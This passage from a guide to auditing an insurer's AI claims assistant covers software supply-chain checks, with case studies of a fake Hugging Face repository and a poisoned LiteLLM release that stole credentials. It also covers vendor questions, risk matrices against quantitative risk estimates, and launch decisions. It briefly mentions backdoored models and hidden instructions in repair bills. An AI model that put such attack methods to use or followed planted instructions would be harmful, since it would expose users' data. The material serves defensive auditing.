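| Code that loads the model | It runs harmful commands on the engineers' computers | Read it, or use a file format that needs none |
| Software libraries | A release contains malware or a known flaw | Fixed versions with hashes; vulnerability lookup |
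| Scan reader | The vendor changes it without notice, has an outage, or trains its own models on the claims | Contract; test scans |
| Rented servers | The host has an outage or closes the account | Contract; a trial run on other servers |
| Connected tools, such as the claims database | They give the assistant more access than it needs | Permissions of the assistant's account |

### Bills of materials

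A bill of materials lists a system's components with their versions and origins. Software can generate most of it, usually in one of two formats. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation and began as a way to record software licences. CycloneDX comes from OWASP and has always focused more on security. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes their core capabilities as comparable.

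Both formats record each component's name, version, supplier, licence, hashes and dependencies. Recent versions of SPDX also have fields for an AI model's training, limitations and datasets, and recent versions of CycloneDX can include a model card, which summarises what the model is for and how it performed in tests. The auditor can accept whichever format the engineers' tools already produce.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what a bill of materials for AI should contain. For each model, this includes the producer, version, licence, hash and lineage (the earlier models it came from). For the whole system, it includes the flow of data to outside services. In the insurer's case, this would show that customers' claims travel to the vendor's servers. Whoever compiles the bill of materials should write "unknown" if they cannot find a version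 number or obtain a file to hash, so that an auditor can tell they looked, which a blank would not show.

A bill of materials can include every required field and still contain little information. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated one for each of 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a public model-sharing hub. All the required fields were present, but the information on limitations, responsible use and environmental impact was often thin or missing because the tool could only collect what publishers had provided. The auditor should therefore read these AI fields first.

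The insurer can also ask the scan reader's vendor for a software bill of materials. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, written with agencies from several other countries, covers software in general. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* explains that the software covered includes hosted services, and that organisations buying software should request an SBOM.

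### The fake OpenAI model

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal details in text. An insurer might well want such a tool. By 7 May, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter was among the top trending repositories on Hugging Face. The security company HiddenLayer discovered that it was a fake (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository*, 2026).

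The impostor had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to the real documentation, and added an instruction to run a start-up script. The script first ran a fake model training routine. It then called a function that was named as if it verified a checksum but that turned off a security check on web connections, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows computers, this installed a program that stole passwords, browser cookies and access keys.

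Because the command was stored elsewhere, the attacker could change it without touching the repository. Scanning the repository's files would therefore not show what the script would do later.

The repository's popularity was also misleading. It had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. The names of 657 accounts that liked it followed one of two patterns typical of automatic generation. Hugging Face has since disabled the repository, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo* (2026).

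Following the link on OpenAI's own website would have exposed the fake in two minutes, because it led to a different account. The insurer's auditor should trace the base model the same way, starting from its developer's website, then ask the engineers for the exact address and date of their download.

The auditor also needs to know what code ran when the engineers loaded the model. Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that can contain commands as well as numbers, so loading one can run an attacker's code. The newer safetensors format holds only the numbers and their labels. But a repository with a safe model file may also contain scripts, and engineers sometimes change a setting to let them run. The auditor can search the insurer's code for that setting in minutes. If the model needs a custom script, someone should read it, save a copy of that exact version and run that copy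 on a computer with no customer data or internet access.

### The compromised LiteLLM package

LiteLLM is a free Python library that lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. The malware stole passwords, cloud keys and other credentials. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner used in LiteLLM's release process.

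People downloaded the bad versions more than 119,000 times, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). PyPI blocked them 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM puts this at about 40 minutes, so the longer period is safer for anyone checking whether they were affected. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations at the time took whatever version was newest.

Pinning would have protected those users. Engineers who pin a library specify the exact version to install, preferably with the hash of each file. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run package of the software, used pinned libraries and was unaffected. A waiting period would have worked too. Installation tools can ignore any release less than three days old, and the first report of this malware came 79 minutes after the upload. But a waiting period also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI recommends combining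 it with vulnerability scans.

Pinning a component to a version number without a hash gives less protection than it seems to. Until July 2026, someone who had stolen a publisher's credentials could add a new file to an old release on PyPI. PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to an announcement quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). Even a hash does not help if the engineers pinned a bad version, as *Your AI Gateway Got Owned* (2026) points out.

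The auditor checks the bill of materials against a public vulnerability database to find known problems. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), for example, is the entry for the LiteLLM attack. The search takes minutes, but it can find only problems that somebody has already reported, so it would have missed the LiteLLM attack on the morning it happened.

Suppose the insurer's assistant uses 140 libraries. The engineers have pinned 129 of them, and the search finds known flaws in six. For each flaw, the auditor asks whether the assistant uses the affected part of the library. The engineers can pin the 11 unpinned libraries at their installed versions that afternoon, so the assistant under test doesn't change.

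### What hashes and signatures prove

A digital signature is a code made from a file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. An attestation is a signed statement about how a release was built. Neither proves that a release is safe, though people often treat them as if they did.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one that produced the reference hash | Who made the file and whether it is safe |
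| Signature | Someone with the signer's key signed this exact file | Whether a thief had the key, and whether the signer was careful or honest |
| Attestation | The release came from a particular version of the source code through a particular build process | Whether the source code and build process were sound |

The malicious LiteLLM 1.82.8 file matched its hash on PyPI because PyPI had computed the hash from that file. A reference hash is useful only if it comes from a trustworthy copy. A missing attestation would have been a better clue if LiteLLM had already been publishing with attestations, since the attackers appear to have bypassed its normal release process. LiteLLM adopted that publishing method only after the attack. It has since checked its earlier releases against the public source code, a slower method that does not depend on the publisher's credentials.

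For the base model, the auditor computes the hash of the insurer's downloaded file and compares it with the one on the publisher's website. If they match, the insurer has the file that the publisher meant to release. The model could still be bad at judging storm damage or contain a backdoor from poisoned training data.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the publisher's hash no longer matches. The engineers need to compute a new hash for the version under test and, on launch day, compare it with the hash of the file on the live server.

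### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

People may disagree about whether to use a model even when nobody doubts who made it. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

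Companies use Chinese AI models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones. According to *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 guest and host exchanges a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer.

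The committees worry most about dependence on Chinese models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and China has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The committees also warn that people can rename and adapt a model until its origin is hard to trace, and that ordinary tests may miss differences in its behaviour. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees' 12 recommendations include an AI bill of materials and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

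The committees also accuse Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy American models. China's foreign ministry earlier called similar US claims groundless, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. Some of the committees' evidence is classified, so outsiders cannot fully judge it.

The argument about data is weak for a company that runs the model itself. The committees acknowledge that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. The argument about dependence is stronger, but it applies to American suppliers too. Belo lost access to Claude overnight, whereas a company with its own copy of a model's weights can keep using them while it looks for a replacement. The concern about hidden behaviour is the hardest to dismiss, because no practical amount of testing can rule out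 a backdoor in a model from any country. If a government can put pressure on the developer, that is a reason for extra caution in sensitive work.

The committees' recommendations would not bind an EU insurer with no US government contracts. If the insurer's base model is derived from a Chinese one, the auditor should record that, save the licence as it stood on the download date, and block the model's server from making outside connections it does not need. The engineers should estimate how long it would take to replace the model. Rejecting the model solely for its Chinese origin would be a policy decision for the insurer's board, not an audit finding.

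### Questions for the scan reader's vendor

The insurer can inspect the base model's files, but the scan reader runs on the vendor's computers. The auditor should send the vendor questions on day 1, because the vendor may need several days to answer. The periods below are examples.

| Question | Contract term to look for | Can the insurer find out by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Which version will process our claims, and when will it change? | 30 days' notice, with the old version available until then | Partly, by repeating the same test scans |
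| Who else receives the claims, and does anyone train models on them? | No use beyond the service; approval of subcontractors | No |
| What happens in an outage? | A deadline for restoring service | Partly, by rehearsing without the reader |
| How soon will you tell us about a security incident? | Notice within 24 hours | No |
| May our auditors examine your records? | A right to audit, including after an incident | Yes, by reading the contract |

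DORA already requires some of these terms. Under the GDPR, a company may process personal data for the insurer only on the insurer's documented instructions. If the contract lets the vendor use customers' claims to "improve its services", the insurer's lawyers need to review that clause before launch.

A careless vendor can change the reader overnight, even under a good contract. The engineers can send it the same 50 scans every morning and compare the extracted amounts with the correct ones. If the reader normally gets one amount wrong and suddenly gets nine wrong, someone should stop the assistant and call the vendor.

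The auditor should also ask the insurer to rehearse an outage. At 4,000 claims a month, the insurer receives about 190 each working day, so a two-day failure would delay roughly 380 claims. The handlers can process claims without the assistant now, but they may not be able to in two years if the insurer has halved their number.

### Why audits stop at the vendor's door

Vendors seldom take part in AI audits, at least in the research literature. For their August 2026 review, Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on auditing whole systems. Only 15 of these (25.9%) directly involved outside vendors, who helped supply evidence but did not lead the audit. The researchers describe nearly 75% of the audits as internal. These figures include many proposals that nobody had carried out, so they don't show how often companies question their vendors.

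The main obstacle was access to datasets and model parameters, which outside companies often hold and may regard as trade secrets. This problem arose in an audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca because partners had supplied some of the training data and models. Auditors of the hiring platform Pymetrics limited their work to one product, partly because they could not access others.

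Davis and colleagues argue that trade secrets are a poor excuse for limiting auditors' access, since other industries have them too. Under an international audit programme for medical devices, regulators get full access to the systems they audit. The insurer's auditors don't have that power, and because the assistant is not high-risk under the AI Act, they must rely mostly on the contract and on the vendor's wish to keep the insurer as a customer.

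### When a vendor will not answer

A vendor may refuse to answer because it has something to hide, because its lawyer is cautious, or because its only support engineer is overworked. The auditor should first make answering easier by offering to sign a confidentiality agreement or view the records on a video call. The insurer's purchasing manager can also ask, and will probably get a faster reply if the contract is due for renewal.

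If that fails, the auditor treats the vendor's refusal like any other missing evidence and gives no credit for unproven controls, even if the vendor has a certificate. The next step depends on whether the insurer can protect itself without the vendor's answer.

Suppose the vendor replies on day 5 that its version history and its use of customers' data are both confidential. The insurer can largely work around the missing version history by repeating its test scans and having a handler compare the total on each repair bill with the original image before anyone refuses the claim. At one minute per claim, checking 190 claims a day would take a little over three hours.

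No test can show what the vendor does with claims after reading them. Sending fewer details would help, but a repair bill usually includes a name and address. The auditor should therefore propose, as a condition of launch, that the insurer send no live claims to the vendor until the vendor agrees in writing not to train models on the insurer's data. If the vendor refuses, the insurer needs another scan reader, and the auditor would have to retest the assistant with the new one.

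## Comparing model, data and supply-chain risks when time is short

By the end of day 5, the insurer's three auditors have findings that are hard to compare. One has counted ten wrongful refusals in 500 claims. Another has found that a quarter of the "refuse" labels in a sample are wrong. The third is dealing with a vendor that won't say what it does with customers' data. With two days of fieldwork left, they need to put these risks on one scale to decide what to examine next.

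They start with three events that could cost the insurer money in the next year. All the probabilities and losses are assumptions:

| Event | What happens | Chance in a year | 90% range of loss if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | A fault affects a whole batch of claims, and the insurer has to reopen them | 40% | €50,000–500,000 |
| Data disclosure | Customers' claims become public | 5% | €200,000–5 million |
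| Tampered component | A library or model file contains malicious code | 2% | €500,000–20 million |

A 90% range means the auditors see a 5% chance of a loss below it and a 5% chance of a loss above it. The 32 wrongful refusals that get past the handlers each month are a separate matter because they recur and the risk committee has already set a limit for them.

### The risk matrix and its faults

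Many organisations would plot these events on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. People usually score each from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. The insurer's bands might be:

| Score | Likelihood in a year | Loss if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under €10,000 |
| 2 | 1–10% | €10,000–100,000 |
| 3 | 10–30% | €100,000–1 million |
| 4 | 30–60% | €1–10 million |
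| 5 | Over 60% | Over €10 million |

A typical model error would cost about €160,000, so it scores 4 × 3 = 12. Tampering would typically cost about €3.2 million and scores 2 × 4 = 8. A typical data disclosure would cost €1 million, exactly on the line between two bands, so one auditor could score it 6 and another 8. Model error ranks first on the matrix, although tampering has a higher average annual cost, at about €119,000 compared with about €81,000 for model error.

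Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that the mathematics of matrices causes such errors even when people use them carefully. One problem is poor resolution. A 1% chance of losing €1 million costs €10,000 a year on average, and a 10% chance of losing €10 million costs €1 million, but both fit in the same cell. Cox found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

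Matrices can be worse than guesswork when the more damaging risks are also the less likely ones. This pattern is quite common, as Eight to Late (2009), a blog on project management, points out. Take a small matrix with two bands on each axis, divided at 50% and €500,000:

| Risk | Rating | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% chance of losing €200,000 | High likelihood, low impact: medium | €110,000 |
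| 35% chance of losing €400,000 | Low likelihood, low impact: low | €140,000 |
| 15% chance of losing €600,000 | Low likelihood, high impact: medium | €90,000 |

The largest risk gets the lowest rating. Someone choosing which risk to treat first would do better to draw lots.

People can also change a rating without changing the risk. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* warns about "accident splitting", or listing one problem as several smaller ones. If the claims director split model error into misread bills and misapplied policies, each with a 20% chance, each entry would score 9 instead of 12. The document also notes that experts who know the matrix may favour estimates that attract less scrutiny from managers.

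### The case for matrices

The best argument for a matrix is speed. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, accepts that matrices have many limitations but finds them very effective for getting timely results in a workshop. They also give engineers, lawyers and managers a shared language. The Ministry of Defence recommends them for an early, coarse sift, but not for checking whether a system meets a numerical target, such as the insurer's limit of 20 wrongful refusals a month.

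Julian Talbot also calls the definitions of impact in Cox's paper a poor example. Better definitions would make ratings less ambiguous, but a cell could still cover a hundredfold range of risk.

Some evidence suggests that matrices help people understand risks. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments in which 2,699 people answered questions about hypothetical floods. Those who saw only text generally did worse than those who saw at least one kind of matrix, but the differences were very small. Changing the axis labels helped more. When each band was five times the previous one, people compared risks better with the labels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 than with 1 to 5.

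These experiments tested readers, not the people who produce the ratings, so they support using a matrix to present results. The international standard on risk assessment techniques also seems to treat the matrix as a way to present results. Its identical Malaysian edition, Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021), lists the matrix among the techniques for recording and reporting, and simulation among those for understanding consequences and likelihood.

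### Hubbard and Seiersen's rapid risk audit

In *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk*, Hubbard and Seiersen (2023) propose replacing the risk matrix with a "rapid risk audit". This is a way of calculating risk, not an audit in the usual sense of checking evidence against criteria. In their chapter *The Rapid Risk Audit*, they present it as not much more complicated than a matrix, and it needs only a spreadsheet.

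The method replaces each part of the matrix with a number, as Goldsworthy (2021), in *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk*, explains in slides on the book's first edition:

1. Instead of scoring likelihood from 1 to 5, people estimate the probability that the event happens in a given period.
2. Instead of scoring impact, they estimate a 90% range for the loss in money.
3. Instead of plotting a point on a grid, they calculate the chance of losing more than any given amount.
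4. Instead of reading off a colour, they compare those chances with what the organisation will tolerate, and rank possible measures by how much loss each removes for its cost.

The simplest version produces only the average yearly loss. For this, the auditors need a distribution that fits the 90% range. They can use the log-normal, which never goes below zero and has a long tail of large losses. For a range from *L* to *U*:

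median = √(*L* × *U*)

σ = ln(*U*/*L*) / 3.29

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

Half of all losses would be below the median. The spread, σ, is the standard deviation of the loss's logarithm, and 3.29 is the width of a 90% range in standard deviations. For model error, the median is about €158,000, σ is 0.70 and the mean is about €202,000. With a 40% chance of the event, the average yearly loss is:

0.40 × €202,000 ≈ €81,000

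The next version is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which the spreadsheet simulates the same year many times. In each simulated year, random numbers determine whether each event happens and, if so, how large the loss is, based on that event's loss distribution. Tampering would occur about 2,000 times in 100,000 simulated years, but only about 20 times in 1,000, which is too few for a stable average.

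Seiersen's *How To Do Rapid Risk Interviews* describes an even quicker version for a new head of security with no staff or budget. Each interview takes at most a couple of hours, and the whole summary takes a week. In one example, a company gives low, middle and high estimates of how many records a ransomware attack could expose: 5 million, 35 million and 50 million. At $0.58 a record, the losses are $2.9 million, $20.3 million and $29 million. Seiersen weights them by 30%, 40% and 30% to get an average of $17.7 million, then multiplies by a 2.5% yearly chance to get an expected yearly loss of $443,000.

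Seiersen uses the same 2.5% for every event, so the ranking depends only on the size of the loss. This is a poor shortcut for the insurer because it would cut the estimated average yearly loss from model error from €81,000 to about €5,000. Estimating three separate probabilities takes only a few more minutes.

### Three measures, three rankings

Here are the insurer's results:

| | Model error | Data disclosure | Tampered component |
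|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | **40%** | 5% | 2% |
| Average loss when it happens | €202,000 | €1.6 million | **€5.9 million** |
| Average yearly loss | €81,000 | €81,000 | **€119,000** |
| Chance of losing over €1 million | 0.2% | **2.5%** | 1.7% |
| Chance of losing over €5 million | Almost 0 | 0.25% | **0.7%** |

Model error is the most likely event, tampering has the highest average yearly loss, and data disclosure is the most likely to cost more than €1 million. Auditors asked for "the biggest risk" therefore have to find out how the answer will be used.

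The operations manager who schedules staff to reopen claims needs to know how likely each risk is. Someone dividing a security budget should mostly look at average yearly loss. A small insurer that could not survive a loss of €1 million should care most about the chance of exceeding that amount. The ranking depends on the threshold, because tampering is more likely than data disclosure to cause losses above about €1.8 million.

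Model error and data disclosure cost the insurer the same on average. It could pay for a model error every two or three years out of its ordinary budget, but a data disclosure, which would probably not happen for many years, might cost several million euros at once.

The board can also set a limit for all three risks together. Suppose it accepts a 3% chance of losing more than €1 million in a year. If the events are independent, the simulation should give a chance of about 4.5%, which is over the insurer's limit even though each event alone is below 3%. A matrix with one event in each cell would not show this.

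The auditors should choose the measure before they calculate. Otherwise, the claims director can pick whichever ranking makes the assistant look best.

### Where to spend the next auditor-day

The auditors need to estimate how much another day's work would reduce the loss from each risk. The largest risk isn't always the best one to work on, because there may be little that anyone can do about it in a day.

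Suppose that a day spent checking components would remove 70% of the average loss from tampering. The auditor would compare file hashes, look for unexplained code and trace libraries to their publishers. A day of additional model tests would remove 25% of the loss from model error, since the auditors have already found the commonest faults:

Components: 0.70 × €119,000 ≈ €83,000

Model tests: 0.25 × €81,000 ≈ €20,000

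The auditors should check the components. Both figures assume that the insurer would fix whatever the auditors found.

The percentages are guesses, so the auditors should check how wrong they could be before the choice changed. Model tests would be the better use of the day only if the component check removed less than 17% of the loss from tampering, or if the yearly chance of tampering were below about 0.5%, rather than the estimated 2%. If all three auditors think both are unlikely, they don't need to settle whether the chance is 1% or 3%.

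The best use of the second day may be different. The component check would leave about €36,000 of the average yearly loss from tampering. A second day on components would have to remove more than half of that to beat the model tests, which is unlikely if the auditor did the easiest checks first.

### When a check cannot change the decision

According to Analytics' *Reducing cybersecurity risk* (2016), Hubbard's wider method includes estimating the value of information before collecting it. The value of a check is the expected cost of deciding now minus the expected cost of deciding after the check.

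Suppose the insurer could remove the risk of tampering by rebuilding the assistant from clean copies for €150,000. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the 2% is the chance that a harmful component is already in place. Without a check, the insurer would not rebuild, because the average loss of €119,000 is less than the cost of rebuilding.

Suppose a check finds 70% of tampering and never gives a false alarm. It has a 1.4% chance of finding tampering, in which case the insurer pays for a rebuild, and this adds €2,100 to the average cost. The tampering it misses adds about €36,000. The average cost is then €38,000, compared with €119,000 without the check, so the check is worth about €81,000.

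If a rebuild cost only €20,000, the insurer should skip the check and rebuild, because even a clean result would leave a risk of about €36,000, more than the cost of the rebuild. The check would also be worthless if managers would launch the assistant unchanged whatever the auditor found.

More testing can be nearly useless. The auditors estimate that 32 wrongful refusals get through each month, above the limit of 20. With handlers catching 60% of mistakes, testing another 500 ordinary claims would bring the estimate within the limit only if it found two or fewer wrongful refusals. If the true rate of wrongful refusals is 2%, the chance of that is about 0.3%. The auditors would do better to test whether a second reviewer catches more mistakes.

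On the other hand, a very small sample can be valuable when the auditors know almost nothing. Goldsworthy's slides include the "rule of five". If someone picks five cases at random, the chance that the median of all cases lies between the smallest and largest of the five is:

1 − 2 × (1/2)^5 = 93.75%

In an hour, the auditors could look up the cost of correcting five randomly chosen batches of past claims and get a reasonable idea of the typical cost, but they would learn very little about the worst case.

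### How good are the estimates?

People tend to be too sure of their estimates. A table in *The Failure of Risk Management and How to Fix It* (Hubbard, 2024) covers more than 2,000 people who gave 90% ranges for trivia questions. Before training, only 55% of their ranges contained the right answer. After training, 86% did. A person whose 90% ranges are right about 90% of the time is well calibrated.

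Overconfidence can greatly distort the insurer's figures. If the auditors' range for tampering, €500,000 to €20 million, has only a 55% chance of containing the true loss, the log-normal curve must be much wider, and the average yearly loss rises from €119,000 to about €1.2 million. Much of that average comes from extreme losses, some perhaps larger than the company could pay. The auditors should not report the average to the nearest thousand without warning that it could change tenfold.

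If all three ranges are equally overconfident, tampering still has the highest average loss, followed by data disclosure and model error, so the auditors can trust the order more than the amounts.

Experts are also inconsistent. Hubbard's company collected more than 30,000 probability estimates from analysts, including over 2,000 pairs where the same expert judged the same scenario twice. Inconsistency accounted for 21% of the variation in their answers. Hubbard sells this kind of analysis and training, so independent figures would be better. Auditors can easily repeat the test by including the same question twice in a list.

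The online guide *Simple Risk Analysis* recommends having several people forecast separately, discuss their answers, revise them and take the average. It also recommends scoring the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For an event that happened, a 90% forecast would score 0.01 and a 40% forecast would score 0.36.

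Nobody can judge a single 2% forecast this way in a reasonable time, because the event would occur on average once in 50 years. But the audit includes many questions that can be answered quickly. Before anyone counts, each auditor could give a 90% range for the number of wrong labels in the sample of 200 or the share of mistakes that handlers catch. Managers who assumed that handlers catch 75% of mistakes, when the test found 60%, should probably widen their other estimates.

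Hubbard argues that strong evidence supports quantitative methods and that none shows popular scoring methods improve judgement. Much of the evidence for quantitative methods comes from studies in which statistical formulas did better than experts in fields such as medicine and politics. The insurer has no such formula, because its probabilities are also expert judgements. Austin (2016), in *Cipher Book Review, Issue E134*, praised the first edition of Hubbard's book but found some of it "frankly polemical". No study appears to have compared the rapid risk audit with a matrix for AI launches.

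The method is still better than a matrix for choosing among a few serious risks. Its assumptions are visible, so a colleague who thinks the chance of tampering is 1% can change one number and see whether the decision changes.

### Risks that combine

So far the calculation treats the three events as independent, but a tampered library can also disclose data. The malicious LiteLLM releases, for example, stole passwords and cloud keys.

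If disclosure and tampering are independent, the chance of both in one year is 5% × 2% = 0.1%. If half of all tampering incidents also disclose claims, it is 1%. The average total loss stays the same as long as the yearly chance of each event does. The chance of losing over €5 million rises only slightly, because tampering alone is already so expensive.

The link matters more for deciding where to spend the next day. A component check that finds 70% of tampering would now also prevent some disclosures, which adds about €11,000 to the check's value. The auditors must check that their loss range for tampering does not already include the cost of stolen claims, or they will count it twice.

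Two weaknesses that seem minor separately can also create a serious risk together. The auditor testing the model might rate hidden instructions in repair bills as a moderate risk, assuming that a handler would notice them. Another auditor might know that the review rule covers only refusals but see no harm in this, because customers rarely complain about approved claims. Unless they compared notes, neither would realise that nobody would check a fraudulent claim that the model had approved.

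A simulation alone won't reveal such links. At the end of day 5, the auditors should go through their main findings in pairs and ask whether one makes the other more likely or more damaging. Ten findings make 45 pairs, which would take an hour and a half at two minutes each.

The insurer's other systems may share the same weakness if, for example, the fraud detector uses the same library. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft for NIST, describes how registers of technology risks feed into a risk profile for the whole organisation. The auditors' entry should therefore name the shared component, or the board may mistake one large risk for two small ones.

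### What should stay out of the total

Some findings should never go into an average. The clearest case is a legal bar, such as a missing data protection impact assessment. Auditors should not multiply the likely fine by the chance of getting caught and compare the result with the profit from launching on time.

Auditors should also set a separate limit for severe harm to a person. Suppose a customer has moved to escape a violent former partner, and the assistant puts the new address in the former partner's claim file. The insurer might pay only modest compensation, but no saving elsewhere makes up for the danger to the customer. The auditors should report any such fault separately and say what would prevent it, such as stricter separation of customers' files.

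Harm to outsiders is the easiest to overlook. Sutherland and colleagues point out that the "impact" on a risk matrix leaves out effects on people outside the assessment. In a risk model based only on the insurer's money, wrongful refusals can even appear as a profit. If the average valid claim is €3,000, refusing 32 a month saves the insurer €96,000, before any later payments on appeal.

Reporting the 32 families next to the figures in euros is clearer than including customers' losses in the calculation, because a winter under a leaking roof has no agreed price and a single total would hide who suffers the loss. Including those losses is still better than ignoring them. The auditors should check for legal prohibitions and breaches of fixed limits before ranking the remaining risks by their cost in euros.

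### Scoring by fixed rules

A team that distrusts expert estimates can score controls by fixed rules instead. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) does this with evidence such as configuration files and scan reports. It defines 62 controls, and an assessor scores each from 0 to 3. The rules then use MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, to rate how feasible each attack is, also from 0 to 3.

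Some controls are mandatory for a defence, and others can substitute for one another. The strength of a defence is:

min(weakest mandatory control, strongest substitute)

For example, if fixed library versions score 3 and file hashes score 0, and both are mandatory, the defence scores 0 whatever the substitutes score. If that defence is essential against an attack, the attack gets the maximum feasibility of 3. Averaging the two scores would have hidden the missing hashes.

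Huang and colleagues used a program to check 302 logical statements about their rules and found no counterexample. Among other things, this proved that strengthening a control can never make an attack seem more feasible under those rules. The ratings may still not match how often real attacks succeed.

They then assessed five open-source projects, using the 15 controls for which public code could provide evidence. They also recalculated the results as if up to eight controls in each project had the top score. The index in this table is the sum of feasibility times impact over 54 attacks:

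| Project | Index before | Index after | Attacks at maximum feasibility, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 | 184 | 19 | 19 |
| vLLM | 232 | 210 | 25 | 25 |
| Ultralytics | 298 | 256 | 42 | 38 |
| TorchServe | 268 | 230 | 30 | 25 |
| Cassava example | 324 | 266 | 54 | 43 |

The index fell by between 7% and 18%, but every project still had attacks at maximum feasibility because other essential defences were missing. A manager who saw only the index might think KServe had become safer against its worst attacks, when the number of those attacks had not changed.

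Huang and colleagues also added an automatic security scan and a bill-of-materials generator to copies of KServe and vLLM. In each project, this lowered the feasibility of only one attack, from 1 to 0.

The scores still depend partly on the assessor. When two people scored the same 15 controls in two of the projects, their scores matched exactly in 60% of cases and were within one point of each other in 96.7%. The scores depend even more on the choice of rules. When Huang and colleagues made every control mandatory, all 54 attacks received the maximum rating in all five projects, both before and after the improvements.

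The method cannot rank the insurer's three risks because it covers only deliberate attacks, leaves out their probability, and in these tests gave every attack the same impact. It also treats a control without public evidence as missing, which may be unfair to an organisation that keeps good private records. It would be more useful after the component check, when the auditors could score the old and new versions under the same rules and see which attacks still lack an essential defence.

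## The launch decision, the audit report and checks after launch

On day 10, the auditors take their ranked findings to the executive who signed the scope. The executive has five options:

| Decision | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Launch | The evidence covers the main risks, and all of them are within tolerance |
| Launch with conditions | Someone can fix the remaining problems, and prove it, by a fixed date |
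| Limited trial | The main doubts are about real use, and the insurer could put right a small number of mistakes |
| Delay | A particular missing test or document could change the decision |
| Refuse | The launch would be illegal, or no available control would reduce the harm enough |

A launch condition is a requirement that the insurer must meet, before or during release, for the approval to hold. Executives like conditions because they seem to please everyone, but a condition is useful only if someone can check whether it has been met. "Improve human oversight" is too vague to check, so the condition should name a specific change, such as hiding the assistant's recommendation on the reviewer's screen.

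A trial can take two forms. *AI Application Operations* (2026) describes a canary release, in which a small share of real cases goes through the new system and the company uses the results to decide whether to expand the release or go back. In a shadow release, the system runs on live cases but nobody acts on its output. A shadow release of the assistant could not wrongly refuse anyone, but it would not show how handlers react to the assistant's recommendations, which is the insurer's biggest worry.

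### Who decides and who accepts the risk

The auditors should not make the launch decision, because they may later have to audit its results. US federal agencies separate the two jobs through an "authorization to operate", part of NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). Butler and Douglas, in *Authorization to Operate Field Guide*, describe it as a senior official's management decision to let a system run and explicitly accept the risk.

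Under a form from the US tax agency, the IRS, authorisation lasts three years, and the official can change the end date over concerns about the system's security. The system's owner promises to fix the known risks and report progress every quarter. Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization* describes an alternative with no end date, in which the official reviews the risk at fixed intervals. An end date is safer for a new AI system because the system stops if everyone forgets the review.

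Suppose the claims director wants the assistant to handle all 4,000 claims a month from the first day, and the executive agrees despite the auditors' finding. The executive should accept the risk in writing, name the finding, give a reason and set a date for reconsidering the decision. The head of internal audit can still take the matter to the board.

US agencies must publish their waivers of the rules for high-impact AI, with a justification, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. The insurer has no such duty, but an executive who knows the board will read the reason will probably choose it more carefully.

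### The insurer's decision

A full launch would produce about 32 wrongful refusals a month, above the limit of 20. A second review might reduce this to 13, but nobody has tested it. The executive therefore approves a trial on 10% of claims. Software picks these claims at random, so handlers cannot give the assistant only the easy ones.

A trial reduces the number of people harmed without changing the error rate. On 400 claims a month, the assistant would wrongly recommend about eight refusals, and one round of review would let through about three. That sounds far better than 20, but it is 0.8% of the claims in the trial, and the risk committee's limit is 0.5%. The fair limit for 400 claims is two a month. If second reviewers also catch 60% of the mistakes that reach them, the trial should stay within it:

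400 × 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 wrongful refusals a month.

The approval runs from 11 January to 9 April 2027, with these conditions:

| Condition | Owner | Due | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
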